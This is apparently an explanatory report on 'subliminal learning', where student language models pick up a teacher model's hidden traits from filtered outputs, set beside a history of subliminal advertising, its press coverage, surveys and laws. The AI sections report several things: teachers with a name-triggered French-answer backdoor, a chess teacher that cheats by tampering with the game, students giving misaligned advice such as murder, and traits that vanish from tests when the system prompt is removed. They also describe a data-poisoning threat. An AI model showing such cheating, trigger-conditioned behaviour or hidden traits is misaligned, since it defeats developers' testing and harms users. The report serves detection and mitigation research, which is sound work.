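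The researchers gave that student the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, as well as the text. A student trained only on the teacher's text learned the correct answer format but accounted for none of the variation. A company training one of its own models on another can supply these probabilities, but someone who copies text from a website usually can't.

In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5 per cent of such questions and never for questions with a man's name or no name. The team also made a teacher that cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the original model and at most 7 per cent for the control students.

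These results make the safety concern more serious, because behaviour that appears only under certain conditions is easy to miss in testing. But the student always showed less of the behaviour than the teacher, and Dubiński and colleagues say the amount of transfer is sensitive to the setup. They present their results as proof that such transfer can happen and do not estimate how often it would.

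The experiments on skills also tested the steering-vector account. The best single vector the team could find performed as well as the student on inputs like those in the teacher's training. On inputs outside that range, the vector accounted for 11 per cent of the variation and the student accounted for 29 per cent, so for skills, at least, the student had learned more than one fixed shift.

### Chains of students and judges' scores

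A trait could survive for several generations if developers train one model on another's output and then use the second to train a third. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built three chains of ten students. Each student started as a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B and learned only from the previous student's filtered numbers.

The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Their students did so in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. After the first generation of students, the rate fell by an average of about 10 per cent of its previous value per generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

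The exact rates may not be typical. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the number filter. Among teachers made by the same procedure, that share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. Another teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, which left too little data to pass the preference on.

When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the owl teachers. Anyone who tested these students without the usual system prompt would have wrongly concluded that the preference was gone.

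A trait may pass from teacher to student even when the student never sees the teacher's writing. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a judge scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write invented words or numbers, which a judge with a favourite animal scored. They compared each student with one whose judge favoured a different animal.

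A statistically reliable shift towards the judge's favourite appeared in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, after correcting for the number of tests. Removing the part of the scores that differed between the two judges eliminated the shift. But the shift was tiny. In a typical case, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 7 per cent between the students, and the animals they actually named hardly changed.

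The signal was also easier to explain than in the owl experiment. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their favourite animal's name, and they favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Kim and Choi report that a judge's preference for rude or harsh answers can also pass to a student through scores, which matters more because AI companies widely use models as judges. For now, the evidence that a judge's hidden preference changes a student's answers is much weaker than the evidence from training on a teacher's text.

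### Detecting and preventing transfer

The Zurich team's classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's lists from control lists. Even a perfect classifier could not show how much the lists would affect a student, because the same lists can have almost no effect under one training method and a large effect under another. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone checking generated data also consider how the student will be trained on it.

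Testing the student is also difficult. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a preference can rise sharply during training and then fall again, so a test at the end may miss it. Fine-tuning on data from a model with no assigned preference also shifted students' answers, so these tests need a control student too. The size of that shift depended strongly on the trait's starting probability. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices*, a forum post, addresses the risk that researchers will look only at traits where they expect an effect.

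Comparing a student's internal activity with the original model's may reveal more than the student's answers do. Vo and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between a tenth-generation student and the original model, amplified it, and added it to the original. With no system prompt, the altered model mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers, while the student mentioned them in none. The method did not require access to the teacher, but they calculated the difference using questions about animals, so an inspector would need some idea of which topics to ask about.

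Egan and colleagues' method, which looks for a change common to several students of the same teacher, avoids that requirement. They also used it to remove animal preferences with almost no loss of performance on the students' tasks. It can miss a trait that passes unevenly from one dataset to another, but they argue that such a trait would rarely show up in use and so pose little danger. That may be true of a general bad temper, but it is less reassuring for behaviour like the French answers, which a single trigger can produce.

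Findings on prevention also conflict. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* proposes penalising the student, especially early in training, for giving different probabilities from the original model. This substantially reduced unwanted preferences in models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights while keeping much of the improvement on the intended task. Feng and colleagues found that penalising changes to the weights made transfer stronger, as did penalising departures from the original model's probabilities in a related kind of training. The type and timing of the penalty may explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two approaches in the same experiment. Until someone does, developers can't assume that keeping a student close to its starting point will prevent it from picking up a trait.

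### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies documents a deployed AI product that acquired an unwanted trait in this way. In nearly all of them, researchers deliberately gave the teacher a trait and trained a student on that teacher's output alone. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* comes a little closer to ordinary development, though its students are still experimental models. It examines whether students inherit a trait that a released model already had, the high rate of negative emotion in the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B.

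The conditions for transfer occur in practice. Anthropic notes that developers commonly combine distillation with filtering, and the teacher and student may well come from the same base model. But real training data usually mix many sources, and Vo and colleagues list the effect of this mixing as an open question. A trait from one teacher might be too diluted to matter, or several related teachers might reinforce it.

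A real case would also be hard to recognise. If a company's new model shared an odd habit with an older one, both might have learned it from the same web pages, or the filter might have missed some plain examples of it. To attribute the habit to a hidden signal, the company would need to have kept the older model's output and the training settings. It would then need to train a second copy of the new model on equivalent data from a teacher without the habit, and see whether the habit disappeared.

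## Press reports and opinion surveys: what the public was told and believed

Most Americans who heard about subliminal advertising in 1957 read about it in newspapers or magazines, whose writers had little information beyond Vicary's press conference. The Wall Street Journal's reporter joked about flying saucers and qualified the sales figures with "reportedly". Later that autumn, although Vicary had released no further evidence, TIME printed the same two percentages as fact and added that customers had gone to the lobby "obediently".

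Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, opened his editorial of 5 October with "Welcome to 1984". He feared that the device would "break into the deepest and most private parts of the human mind". If it could sell popcorn, he asked, why couldn't it sell a politician or ruin somebody's reputation? The question was reasonable, but readers could easily forget that it depended on whether the device could sell popcorn.

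Messaris quotes an editorial in the *Nation* that called subliminal advertising the "most alarming and outrageous discovery since Mr. Gatling invented his gun". *Newsday* compared it with the atomic bomb. The *Christian Century* called the technique "The Invisible Monster" and told readers to buy only brands that displayed an affidavit promising not to use it. In 1958 the novelist Aldous Huxley imagined a future dictator installing subliminal projectors in schools and hospitals.

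In *Under the Threshold*, Radford (2007) argues that the first reports gave the subject a science-fiction flavour that it never lost. He points to the Journal's "strange mechanism", "close-mouthed men" and flying saucer. The reporter may have meant these details as a hint not to believe the story, but a reader who missed the hint would have pictured strangers fitting a mysterious machine to a projector.

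### Who asked for evidence?

In the passages that later writers quote, neither Cousins nor the *Nation* nor the *Christian Century* asked to see the refreshment stand's takings. The trade press did better. *Broadcasting Telecasting* reported the engineers' doubts about television and Vicary's refusal to explain how he had overcome the problem. *Motion Picture Daily* printed the cinema manager's statement that the test had made no difference. His statement was probably the most useful thing reported in the affair, because he was in a position to know what the stand had sold.

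Vance Packard had tried to check a similar story before Vicary's press conference. Carrie McLaren's essay *Subliminal Advertising* recounts that *The Hidden Persuaders* briefly mentions a New Jersey cinema that flashed split-second advertisements during films. Packard asked the newspaper that had printed the story for its source. A spokesman assured him the facts were sound, but said "the authorities in question are unwilling to come any further into the open".

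McLaren gives the messages as "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola", but the product in Packard's book is ice cream, and Packard doesn't connect the test with Vicary. McLaren suspects that Vicary took credit for an existing story after the book made hidden persuasion a popular subject. The newspaper might instead have picked up an early rumour of Vicary's own test, which Vokey dates to 1956. Either way, Packard's passage probably explains why some later writers think he described Vicary's experiment.

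On 5 October 1958 the British *Sunday Pictorial* reported on its front page that the words "ice cream" had produced a "tremendous upward leap" in sales at an American cinema. The paper may have garbled the popcorn story or repeated the earlier ice cream story.

Robert Barltrop was skeptical in *Advertising by Stealth*, published by the World Socialist Movement. He pointed out that a cinema could sell more ice cream by overheating the auditorium, and he proposed a harder test in which hidden messages would tell the same audience to buy four competing brands. Barltrop had no access to the data, but he saw that the test needed a control group, which most of the alarmed editorials had not mentioned.

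### How the details changed

BBC News swapped Vicary's figures in 2015, giving popcorn the 18.1 per cent rise and Coca-Cola the 57.7. Boing Boing's *Testing subliminal advertising (again)* (2015) and the Australian trade magazine B&T repeated the passage without correcting it. The swap makes hot weather look like a much better explanation for the sales than it is.

Scientific American gives the length of each flash as three milliseconds, the same mistake Van Rillaer made. Somebody probably turned one three-thousandth of a second into three thousandths. The wrong figure is close to the 2.7 milliseconds that Del Hawkins used in his 1970 "Coke" experiment, so it makes the cinema test look more like laboratory research than it was. The article also says Vicary presented "data", but he presented only percentages.

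Sceptics make mistakes too. *Eat Popcorn*, a 2022 article in the *Skeptical Inquirer* about failures in priming research, puts the popcorn increase at 37 per cent, citing two psychology papers rather than a report from 1957. Writers who rely on earlier retellings cannot easily notice a wrong digit.

*UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996), a University of Washington press release about laboratory work by Anthony Greenwald's team, wrongly described the Fort Lee cinema as a drive-in. University of Washington Magazine's *Subliminal messages can affect cognition, researchers show* repeated the error and added that the university's psychologists had "proved" the New Jersey experiment a hoax. They had not. Greenwald had flashed words between strings of consonants on a computer screen and measured small changes in how people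 performed in a word-identification game, which could not show what somebody did in a cinema four decades earlier.

The press release also exaggerated the new finding, which was that participants made fewer mistakes in a word game. Its headline described this as an influence on "behavior", which most readers would take to mean something like buying popcorn.

### Wilson Bryan Key and the ice cubes

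In 1962 Vicary told an advertising trade magazine that his data were too small to be meaningful, but his remarks drew far less attention than his press conference had. In 1973 Wilson Bryan Key, a Canadian professor, published *Subliminal Seduction*, the first of four books arguing that advertisers hide sexual words and images in ordinary pictures. His argument didn't depend on Vicary's popcorn figures. Brannon and Brock consider Key the writer most responsible for the growth of public belief in subliminal manipulation.

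Key's first illustration was a gin advertisement showing a glass with four ice cubes. Messaris agrees that the reflections on the lower three can be traced as the letters S, E and X, though hardly anyone notices until somebody points them out. Key found a volcano, a skull, three wolf faces, a shark and much else in a single whisky advertisement. His third book, *The Clam-Plate Orgy*, takes its title from a restaurant place mat. Key had ordered clams although he disliked them, and went looking for a reason. He found nine human figures and a donkey in the mat's painting of fried clams.

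Unlike Vicary's flashes, these pictures stayed on the page, so readers could look for themselves. That made Key's claim seem easier to check than it was. Finding the letters in the ice shows that people can see them there, but not that an artist put them there deliberately or that they increased gin sales.

People also find what they are told to look for. John Vokey and Don Read showed this in 1985 with songs played backwards. Their listeners could tell whether the singer was a man or a woman, but they heard hidden messages only when the researchers told them what to listen for.

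Vokey and Read also tested Key's claim that the word "sex" makes a picture more memorable. They hid the word three or four times in some holiday slides, put a nonsense syllable in others and left the rest unchanged. None of the viewers reported seeing the hidden word, and they recognised those slides no better than the others, either soon afterwards or two days later. The experiment tested memory rather than sales, but Key said better memory was one of the benefits advertisers were after.

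Advertisers made use of the controversy. In 1990 Seagram's Gin, one of the brands Key had accused, ran advertisements with plainly visible golfers and tennis players in the ice cubes, and McLaren reports that sales rose. The advertising agencies' trade association tried to educate the public with a newspaper advertisement headed "People have been trying to find the breasts in these ice cubes since 1957". The headline confused two scares, since Vicary made his popcorn claim in 1957 and Key made his claim about ice cubes sixteen years later.

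McLaren thinks the controversy helped the industry by giving it a claim that was easy to discredit. Once advertisers had shown that hidden words were nonsense, they could dismiss all worries about manipulation in the same way. Her examples make this plausible, but they don't show that the public became less worried about ordinary advertising.

### What the surveys asked

Ralph Haber of Yale surveyed Americans in May 1958, eight months after the press conference, and published the results the following year. Pratkanis reports that 41 per cent had heard of subliminal advertising, while Elliston, in *The Subliminal Scares*, gives about 42. Half of those who had heard of it, or about one in five of everyone surveyed, thought it unethical. Most said they would keep watching a television programme even if they knew it contained hidden messages.

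Haber concluded that the "man on the street" was less frightened than "the more intellectual writers". His figures and the jokes of the time support this conclusion. Radio stations broadcast whispers of "TV's a bore". In a 1959 coffee commercial by the comedian Stan Freberg, a cartoon man warned viewers about subliminal advertising while fireworks and elephants behind him advertised the brand.

Eric Zanot and colleagues published the next major survey in 1983. They found that 81 per cent of respondents knew the term, and more than 68 per cent of those thought the method worked. Nicolaos Synodinos reported further work on public belief in 1988. Soon afterwards the agency Ogilvy & Mather commissioned a poll to publicise the Seagram's campaign. Rogers and Seiler, in *The Answer is No*, wrote that at least three-quarters of American adults believed advertisers deliberately used the method.

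| Survey or estimate | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haber, 1958 | American public | Had heard of subliminal advertising | 41–42% |
| Haber, 1958 | Those who had heard of it | It is unethical | 50% |
| Haber, 1958 | Apparently those who had heard of it | Would still watch a programme that used it | 69% |
| Zanot and colleagues, 1983 | American public | Had heard of it | 81% |
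| Zanot and colleagues, 1983 | Those who had heard of it | It is effective | over 68% |
| Ogilvy & Mather, about 1990 | 800 people | Advertisers use it to manipulate | 61% |
| Rogers and Seiler's estimate, 1994 | American adults | Advertisers deliberately use it to sell | at least 75% |

The percentages in the last column do not all have the same base. Zanot's 68 per cent covers only the 81 per cent of respondents who had heard of the method, so about 55 per cent of all his respondents had heard of it and believed in it. His 68 per cent should not be compared directly with the 61 per cent in Ogilvy & Mather's poll, because the groups differ and because believing that advertisers use hidden messages is different from believing that the messages work.

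In a random sample of 800 people, chance alone would usually move the Ogilvy & Mather figure by no more than about three and a half percentage points. The wording of the question could move it much further. The word "manipulate" might encourage suspicious people to agree, and the agency wanted a result that would get its client into the newspapers.

The doubling of awareness between 1958 and 1983 is too large to be due to chance. Even if each survey had included only 200 people, the margins of error would be about seven points for 1958 and five for 1983. But the surveys were 25 years apart, so they can't show whether awareness jumped after Key's first book or had been rising since Vicary's press conference. Different ways of choosing respondents could also account for part of the rise.

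The meaning of the term may also have changed. Someone who said yes in 1958 had probably read about flashes in a cinema. By 1993, Rogers and Smith, in *Public Perceptions of Subliminal Advertising*, defined it as material embedded faintly in print, sound or video. That definition covers Key's ice cubes and whispers in music as well as Vicary's flashes. Answers to a survey question that mentions only "subliminal advertising" don't show which of these respondents had in mind.

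Some people also tend to say yes to whatever a survey asks. Researchers could estimate how many by asking about a made-up advertising technique, much as tests of awareness include trials with a blank screen. If a quarter of respondents said they had heard of the made-up technique, the 81 per cent figure would be weaker evidence of public awareness.

Purchases are another sign of what people believe. The National Academies quoted an estimate that about 2,000 individuals and companies in the United States and Canada were producing subliminal self-help products around 1990. Sales of the tapes grew by 10 per cent between 1986 and 1987. Customers presumably had some hope that the tapes would work, although the swapped-label experiments showed that their satisfaction is poor evidence about the hidden content.

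Surveys like these show how far a claim has spread and whether people object to it. They provide no evidence that the method works, because respondents couldn't have noticed a subliminal message. Respondents had mostly learned about the method from the same news stories and books, so widespread belief in it may be no better evidence than a single press conference.

Rogers and Seiler surveyed staff at advertising agencies, brand managers at client companies and people who produced the advertisements, all of whom might have known first-hand whether subliminal advertising was used. According to Appel, they concluded that it "is not, in fact, used". This is better evidence about the industry than a poll of the public, but the respondents had an obvious reason to deny a practice that most people believed was happening and many disliked. The conclusion also can't be true of every period, because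 television and radio stations openly tried hidden messages in the 1950s. The survey makes widespread use in the early 1990s unlikely, but it could have missed a few advertisers who kept quiet.

### The owl experiment in the news

Reporters covering subliminal learning had an advantage over those who covered Vicary because Cloud and colleagues had published their methods and data. Anyone could compare a news story with the paper. In the summary at the top of their July 2025 announcement, the researchers described the owl example and the misaligned models, and said that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. The summary did not include the size of the effect.

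| Account | Model in the owl experiment | Condition for transfer | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper in *Nature* | GPT-4.1 nano | Shared or closely matched starting point | Owls: 12% before training, over 60% after. Misaligned answers: almost 10%, against under 1% for controls |
| Researchers' summary, 2025 | Not named | Same base model | Not given |
| IBM article | GPT-4.1 nano | "Same underlying architecture", then "same base model" | Not given |
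| *Nature* press release, 2026 | GPT-4.1 | "Mainly" when both are the same model | Over 60% against 12%, for animals and trees. None for harmful answers |
| Live Science, 2026 | GPT-4.1 | "Typically" when both share a model | Over 60% against 12%, for owls. None for harmful answers |

In the IBM article *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Brodsky omits the condition from the headline and slightly misstates it in the text by confusing a model's architecture with its base model. An architecture is the layout of a model, while a base model also includes the weights it starts with. Two models can share a layout but have completely different weights, and in the handwritten-digit experiment this difference was enough to stop the transfer. Brodsky quotes Cloud stating the condition correctly and adding, reassuringly, that developers need to worry about the effect in only "a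 limited number of settings".

The same article describes the misaligned teachers as trained to behave in an "insecure" way, giving evasive or incorrect answers. In the paper, "insecure" describes computer code with security holes. Brodsky also overstates the theorem, writing that students will "converge toward" their teacher's behaviour. The theorem shows only that one small step will not take the student in the opposite direction.

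Nature Asia's press release for the *Nature* paper kept the important condition and warned that favourite animals and trees are simple traits. But it named the larger GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4.1 nano, and applied the owl result to favourite animals and trees in general. It also gave 12 per cent as the rate for a student whose teacher had no favourite, but in the paper that is the model's rate before any training. These changes don't make the effect look much stronger or weaker, but someone repeating the experiment from the press release would start with the wrong model.

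Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* repeats two of these errors, since it also names GPT-4.1 and attributes the 12 per cent figure to the neutral teacher's student. Its headline quotes a student model's reply to someone fed up with her husband, and adds that AI can learn violent tendencies from other AI without any mention of violence in the training data. The quotation is genuine, but neither the headline nor the article mentions how rare such answers were. About nine in ten answers from the students trained on numbers were not misaligned.

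The Live Science article opens by describing language models as "secretly teaching each other unwanted habits", as though this were already happening in products people use. In the study, the researchers had deliberately created the teacher models with bad habits. The article later mentions the condition that teacher and student must be the same model, but it also describes the student as "smaller" than the teacher, which a copy of the same model could not be.

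Live Science quotes Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the nonprofit FAR.AI who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, to explain why the result is surprising. He imagines a professor of underwater basket weaving who drinks and gambles, and whose students pick up both habits even though he never mentions them in class. The comparison conveys the surprise well but leaves out the shared starting point. To match the experiment, the students would have to be near-copies of the professor. Hollinsworth includes this condition later, when he warns that an attacker could publish training data to corrupt other people's copies of "the same base model".

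*Nature* headlined a commentary "Bad influence: LLMs can transmit malicious traits using hidden signals". Like the IBM and Live Science headlines, this one omits the same-model condition. The omission matters because the condition determines which developers need to worry. "AI models can pass hidden traits to copies of themselves" would have included it and fitted in the space.

The press release and the Live Science story appeared in April 2026, before the University of Chicago team's challenge over LoRA in June, the Zurich repeat in September and Feng and colleagues' reply in November. It is hard to judge how much coverage those later papers received, but they were less obvious headline material than a chatbot recommending murder. A reader who saw only the April stories would not have learned that a preference can disappear when researchers change the learning rate or the system prompt.

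A journalist who covered only the June paper could have misled readers in the opposite direction, because a story based on its title would have needed correcting by November.

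## Laws, rules and court cases: what officials accepted as evidence

By early November 1957, about 20 members of Congress had written to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, about hidden messages. They included Senators Paul Douglas, Joseph Clark and Jacob Javits. Broadcasting Telecasting reported that they wanted information and expressed alarm at what Representative William Dawson of Utah called the "secret pitch". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, had also heard from citizens. The few who complained feared that somebody would use the technique to "brainwash" Americans with foreign ideologies.

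FCC chairman John Doerfer replied that his agency was investigating but had limited powers. The law forbade it to censor broadcasts. It could review a station's overall programming, including advertising, when the station's licence was up for renewal, but Doerfer doubted that it had complete jurisdiction over hidden messages. The FTC was interested in whether the method itself was improper and whether a particular message made false claims about a product or disparaged a competitor's. "Eat popcorn" does neither because it makes no claim about popcorn.

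Later that month, *Broadcasting* reported that the code board of the broadcasters' trade association had questioned the technique, and that some lawmakers feared political tricks, such as slipping a candidate's name into voters' minds. Murray Carpenter, whose station in Maine was testing hidden messages on its viewers, wrote to Doerfer offering to share his findings.

### The Washington demonstration

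On 13 January 1958, Vicary's company demonstrated its process to the FCC, members of Congress and reporters by flashing "eat popcorn" every five seconds during a television programme. Appel recounts that one senator joked about wanting a hot dog. The trade magazine *Printer's Ink* remarked that the officials had gone to see something they weren't supposed to see, had not seen it, and "seemed satisfied".

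The demonstration could hardly have failed, because Vicary had promised that the audience would notice nothing, which would also have been true if the machine had been switched off. The company could have tested whether the message had any effect by showing half the guests the same programme without the flashes in another room, then counting how many people in each room took popcorn. Even that would not have tested the much shorter flashes Vicary said he had used in the cinema.

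The company also tried to calm fears about elections. *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law review note from the early 1980s, quotes the company's assurance that the technique "would not make a Republican switch to a Democrat" but could help get out the vote. The note points out that this is not very comforting, because turnout often decides elections. The company had no published test of either claim.

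Congress never passed a law on subliminal advertising. According to *Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment* (Silverglate, 1990), members introduced two bills in 1958 and another in 1959, but none got out of committee. In 1958 the National Association of Broadcasters changed its television code to forbid any technique in which "an attempt is made" to convey information below the threshold of normal awareness. Under that wording, a station that tried such a technique broke the code even if no one responded.

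Many later statements that the United States banned subliminal advertising in 1958 are wrong, because the association's code was a voluntary agreement among stations. The association dropped the code in 1983 after the government challenged other parts of it under competition law. In 1990, Silverglate still described the code's restrictions as current.

### "Whether effective or not"

In 1962 an announcer on the CBS quiz show *To Tell the Truth* told viewers that the credits contained subliminal messages. Viewers and the FCC complained. The network then said the announcement was a hoax. The FCC had objected to a message that did not exist, an easy mistake to make because subliminal messages are meant to go unseen.

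The case that finally produced a federal policy involved real subliminal messages. Before Christmas in 1973, several television stations ran an advertisement for a children's game called Husker-Du that flashed the words "Get it" too briefly for most people to notice. The FCC and the FTC received complaints. The company selling the game blamed an "exuberant but misguided young man" at the production house and withdrew the advertisement. An advertising lobbyist later said that the game had sold badly, but poor sales don't show what effect the flashes had.

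On 24 January 1974 the FCC issued a public notice saying that broadcasts with subliminal messages were contrary to the public interest and, "whether effective or not", clearly intended to deceive. The agency therefore needed only to find a message in the broadcast and have reason to think that somebody meant to hide it from the audience. It didn't have to decide whether Vicary had been right or whether "Get it" had sold any games.

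TIME later wrote that subliminal techniques had been against FCC policy since 1957, but the policy dates from 1974. In 1957 Doerfer was still unsure whether he had the power to stop them. The article also reports that the FCC made an emergency exception in 1978, apparently for KAKE-TV in Wichita, Kansas. Police were looking for a murderer who they thought might watch news reports about the killings, so the station hid the message "Contact the chief" in one report. The murderer didn't get in touch. The exception is odd because hiding the message made sense only if such messages might work, which the FCC had carefully avoided saying in its policy.

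The FCC had another chance to apply the policy in September 2000. A Republican advertisement attacking Al Gore's prescription drug plan showed the word "RATS" for a fraction of a second, just before the full word "bureaucrats" appeared. Two Democratic senators asked for an investigation. CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt* reports that the agency wrote to 217 stations that might have shown the advertisement, asking whether executives had known about the word and, if so, why they had broadcast the advertisement. The man who made it called the word a coincidence.

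Those questions made sense under the 1974 policy, which depends on what people knew and intended. Nobody had to show that the word changed any votes. The agency replied to the senators in a 2001 letter, filed as the FCC's *Honorable Ron Wyden and Honorable John B. Breaux*, and penalised no station. The agency could weigh such conduct at renewal, but the "RATS" case shows that revocation is not automatic, although a student website, *The FCC's viewpoint on "subliminal techniques" in radio and TV*, claims that the FCC will revoke a broadcaster's licence if someone proves it used subliminal messages.

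### Is the American rule still in force?

47 CFR 73.4250 never contained a rule, although many articles cite it as the federal rule against subliminal broadcasting. The section had two lines, one pointing readers to the 1974 notice and the other to an information bulletin from November 1977.

In August 2025 the FCC voted to delete even those lines, along with the rest of sections 73.4000 to 73.4280, a long list of references to its policies. FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) explains that the list existed only for convenience and that removing it "will not eliminate the policies at issue". FCC commissioner Gomez objected to deleting real rules by the same quick procedure, but accepted this deletion because the sections weren't substantive. The official notice, FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete; Removal of Obsolete Regulations* (2025), set 20 October 2025 as the effective date unless the agency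 received significant objections. By August 2026 the sections had disappeared from eCFR's *Title 47*, the government's online edition of the rules.

Section 73.4250 is no longer in force in 2026, but the FCC says the 1974 policy still is. Someone who looks up the section and finds nothing could easily conclude that hidden messages are now allowed.

The United States has one binding rule that names subliminal techniques, and it concerns alcohol. In 1979 a campaign group called Action on Deceptive Subliminals cited Wilson Bryan Key's books when it asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms to act against hidden images in drinks advertisements. At a hearing in September 1981, Charles Adams of the advertising agencies' association testified that psychologists had found no evidence that hidden messages worked better than open ones. He also accused Key of seeing a phallic symbol in anything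 longer than it was wide.

The bureau adopted a rule anyway, in 1984. The version for wine, 27 CFR 4.64, is listed under deceptive advertising techniques, and there are matching rules for spirits and beer. They prohibit any technique that conveys "or attempts to convey" a message through images or sounds too brief for a person to perceive at a normal level of awareness. Like the FCC, the bureau avoided having to decide whether the technique worked. But its definition fits Vicary's flashes much better than Key's ice cubes, because a reader can look at a picture in a magazine for as long as he likes. The rule therefore arguably doesn't cover most of what the people who campaigned for it were complaining about.

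### Britain and Australia

The student website also says that Britain and Australia have banned subliminal advertising, with "severe consequences" for anyone who disobeys. Popular accounts often date the bans to 1958. The laws came later, and they are narrower in some ways and broader in others than these accounts suggest.

In 1958 the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, a British trade body, told its members not to use subliminal advertising. The Television Act 1964 required the authority in charge of commercial television to keep out any technical device that used very brief images, or any other means, to influence viewers without their being aware of it. Section 319 of the Communications Act 2003 now requires the regulator, Ofcom, to set standards against techniques which "exploit the possibility" of influencing people without their being "aware, or fully aware", of what has occurred.

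These words cover all of a broadcaster's output, including dramas, news and advertisements. They also apply to messages that viewers half notice. But section 319 applies only to television and radio, so it would not have stopped Vicary, who said he had used a cinema. Parliament wrote about a "possibility", so Ofcom doesn't have to prove that the technique influenced anybody.

A BBC test had already shown how hard it can be to keep a message just below the threshold of awareness. According to the law review note, the BBC broadcast a hidden four-word news item in the mid-1950s and asked viewers to identify it. Of the 430 who replied, 150 said they had seen something and 20 got it right, so the message wasn't subliminal for everyone.

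In Australia, section 123 of the Broadcasting Services Act 1992 lists matters that the industry's own codes may deal with. These include programmes designed to hypnotise the audience and the use of "subliminal perception" or any other technique that attempts to convey information below or near the threshold of normal awareness. The section doesn't make subliminal broadcasting a crime. The regulator has enforced such a code at least once, in 2008, when it found that Network Ten had broken it by showing sponsors' logos for single frames during a music awards ceremony. The network suffered some embarrassment but no severe consequences.

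### Hidden words in court

American lawyers who wrote about subliminal messages in the 1980s often assumed that the messages worked. Silverglate takes his definition of subliminal perception from Key. The law review note says that subliminal persuasion "is ubiquitous" and that evidence of its harm is mounting. Its main sources include Key and Action on Deceptive Subliminals.

The note also cites *Stevens v. Parke, Davis*, a 1973 California Supreme Court decision, as a case in which subliminal advertising helped cause a death. The court wrote that a drug company had used "both direct and subliminal advertising" to calm doctors' fears about a dangerous drug. But the passage is about heavy promotion of the drug and doesn't describe any hidden words. The judges seem to have used "subliminal" to mean subtle.

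In another case from the 1970s, lawyers for a Florida teenager on trial for murder argued that he was suffering from "involuntary subliminal television intoxication". The judge refused to let psychiatrists testify about subliminal persuasion, and the jury convicted him.

The best-known case was also the first in which a court heard scientific evidence at length. On 23 December 1985, two young men in Nevada, Raymond Belknap, 18, and James Vance, 20, spent part of the day drinking beer and smoking marijuana. Belknap then killed himself. Vance tried to do the same and was badly injured; he died three years later. Their families sued the British heavy metal band Judas Priest and its record company, CBS, claiming that the band had hidden the words "do it" in the song "Better by You, Better than Me", on the album *Stained Class*.

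A lyric sheet in the defendants' court papers marks the alleged words seven times, all in the chorus. The families also claimed that other songs contained messages audible when played backwards. These claims were weaker, because listeners readily hear backward messages once they are told what to listen for.

Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead made two rulings in the case, and retellings often merge them. In 1989 the defendants asked him to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects hidden lyrics as it protects any others. He refused. Lawyers usually justify free speech by saying it helps people search for truth, govern themselves or develop as individuals, and Whitehead thought a message the listener cannot notice does none of these. Nobody can argue with such a message or decide to ignore it. He added that people have a right to be free of speech they don't want, and that they cannot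 avoid a message they don't know is there.

The trial was held without a jury in the summer of 1990. (The student website dates it to 1989, the year of the first ruling.) The experts disagreed about whether a hidden command could make somebody act. Howard Shevrin, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, testified for the families that such a command might be more powerful than an open one, because listeners would mistake it for their own impulse. This is a little surprising, because in 1988 he had co-written a critical review of a well-known claim that flashing the message "Mommy and I are one" changes people's behaviour. Timothy Moore, the York University psychologist who had reviewed the field, testified for the defence that no research showed people obeying hidden commands.

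Whitehead accepted that listeners could make out something like "do it" on the record. But he found that this was an accident that occurred when the singer's breath coincided with a guitar sound. He also found that the families had not proved it caused the deaths. He wrote that the research did not establish that subliminal stimuli could "precipitate conduct of this magnitude". The strongest evidence he had heard showed "no behavioral effects other than anxiety, distress or tension".

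The verdict doesn't conflict with the earlier ruling. Whitehead denied hidden messages constitutional protection because of what they are intended to do, and he rejected the claim for damages because nobody had shown that this message had its intended effect. His finding on causation concerned suicide and was limited to the evidence the two sides presented in Reno. Deciding whether the words "eat popcorn" could increase popcorn sales would require different experiments.

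The ruling on speech also did not bind other courts, because it was one trial judge's order. Silverglate, writing before the verdict, thought the ruling threatened artists. He notes that the director of *The Exorcist* used brief images of a death mask and the faint sound of angry bees to make audiences uneasy. If free speech protections don't cover material that people fail to notice, a court could presumably hold a film-maker liable for using such images and sounds.

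### From European television to the AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's 1989 Television without Frontiers Directive provides that advertising "shall not use subliminal techniques". The Audiovisual Media Services Directive of 2010 extended the ban to on-demand services, and a 2018 amendment extended it to advertisements on video-sharing platforms. None of these texts defines a subliminal technique or requires proof that it works.

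The Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is much more demanding. Article 5(1)(a) makes it unlawful to sell, put into service or use an AI system that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if other conditions are also met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause somebody significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

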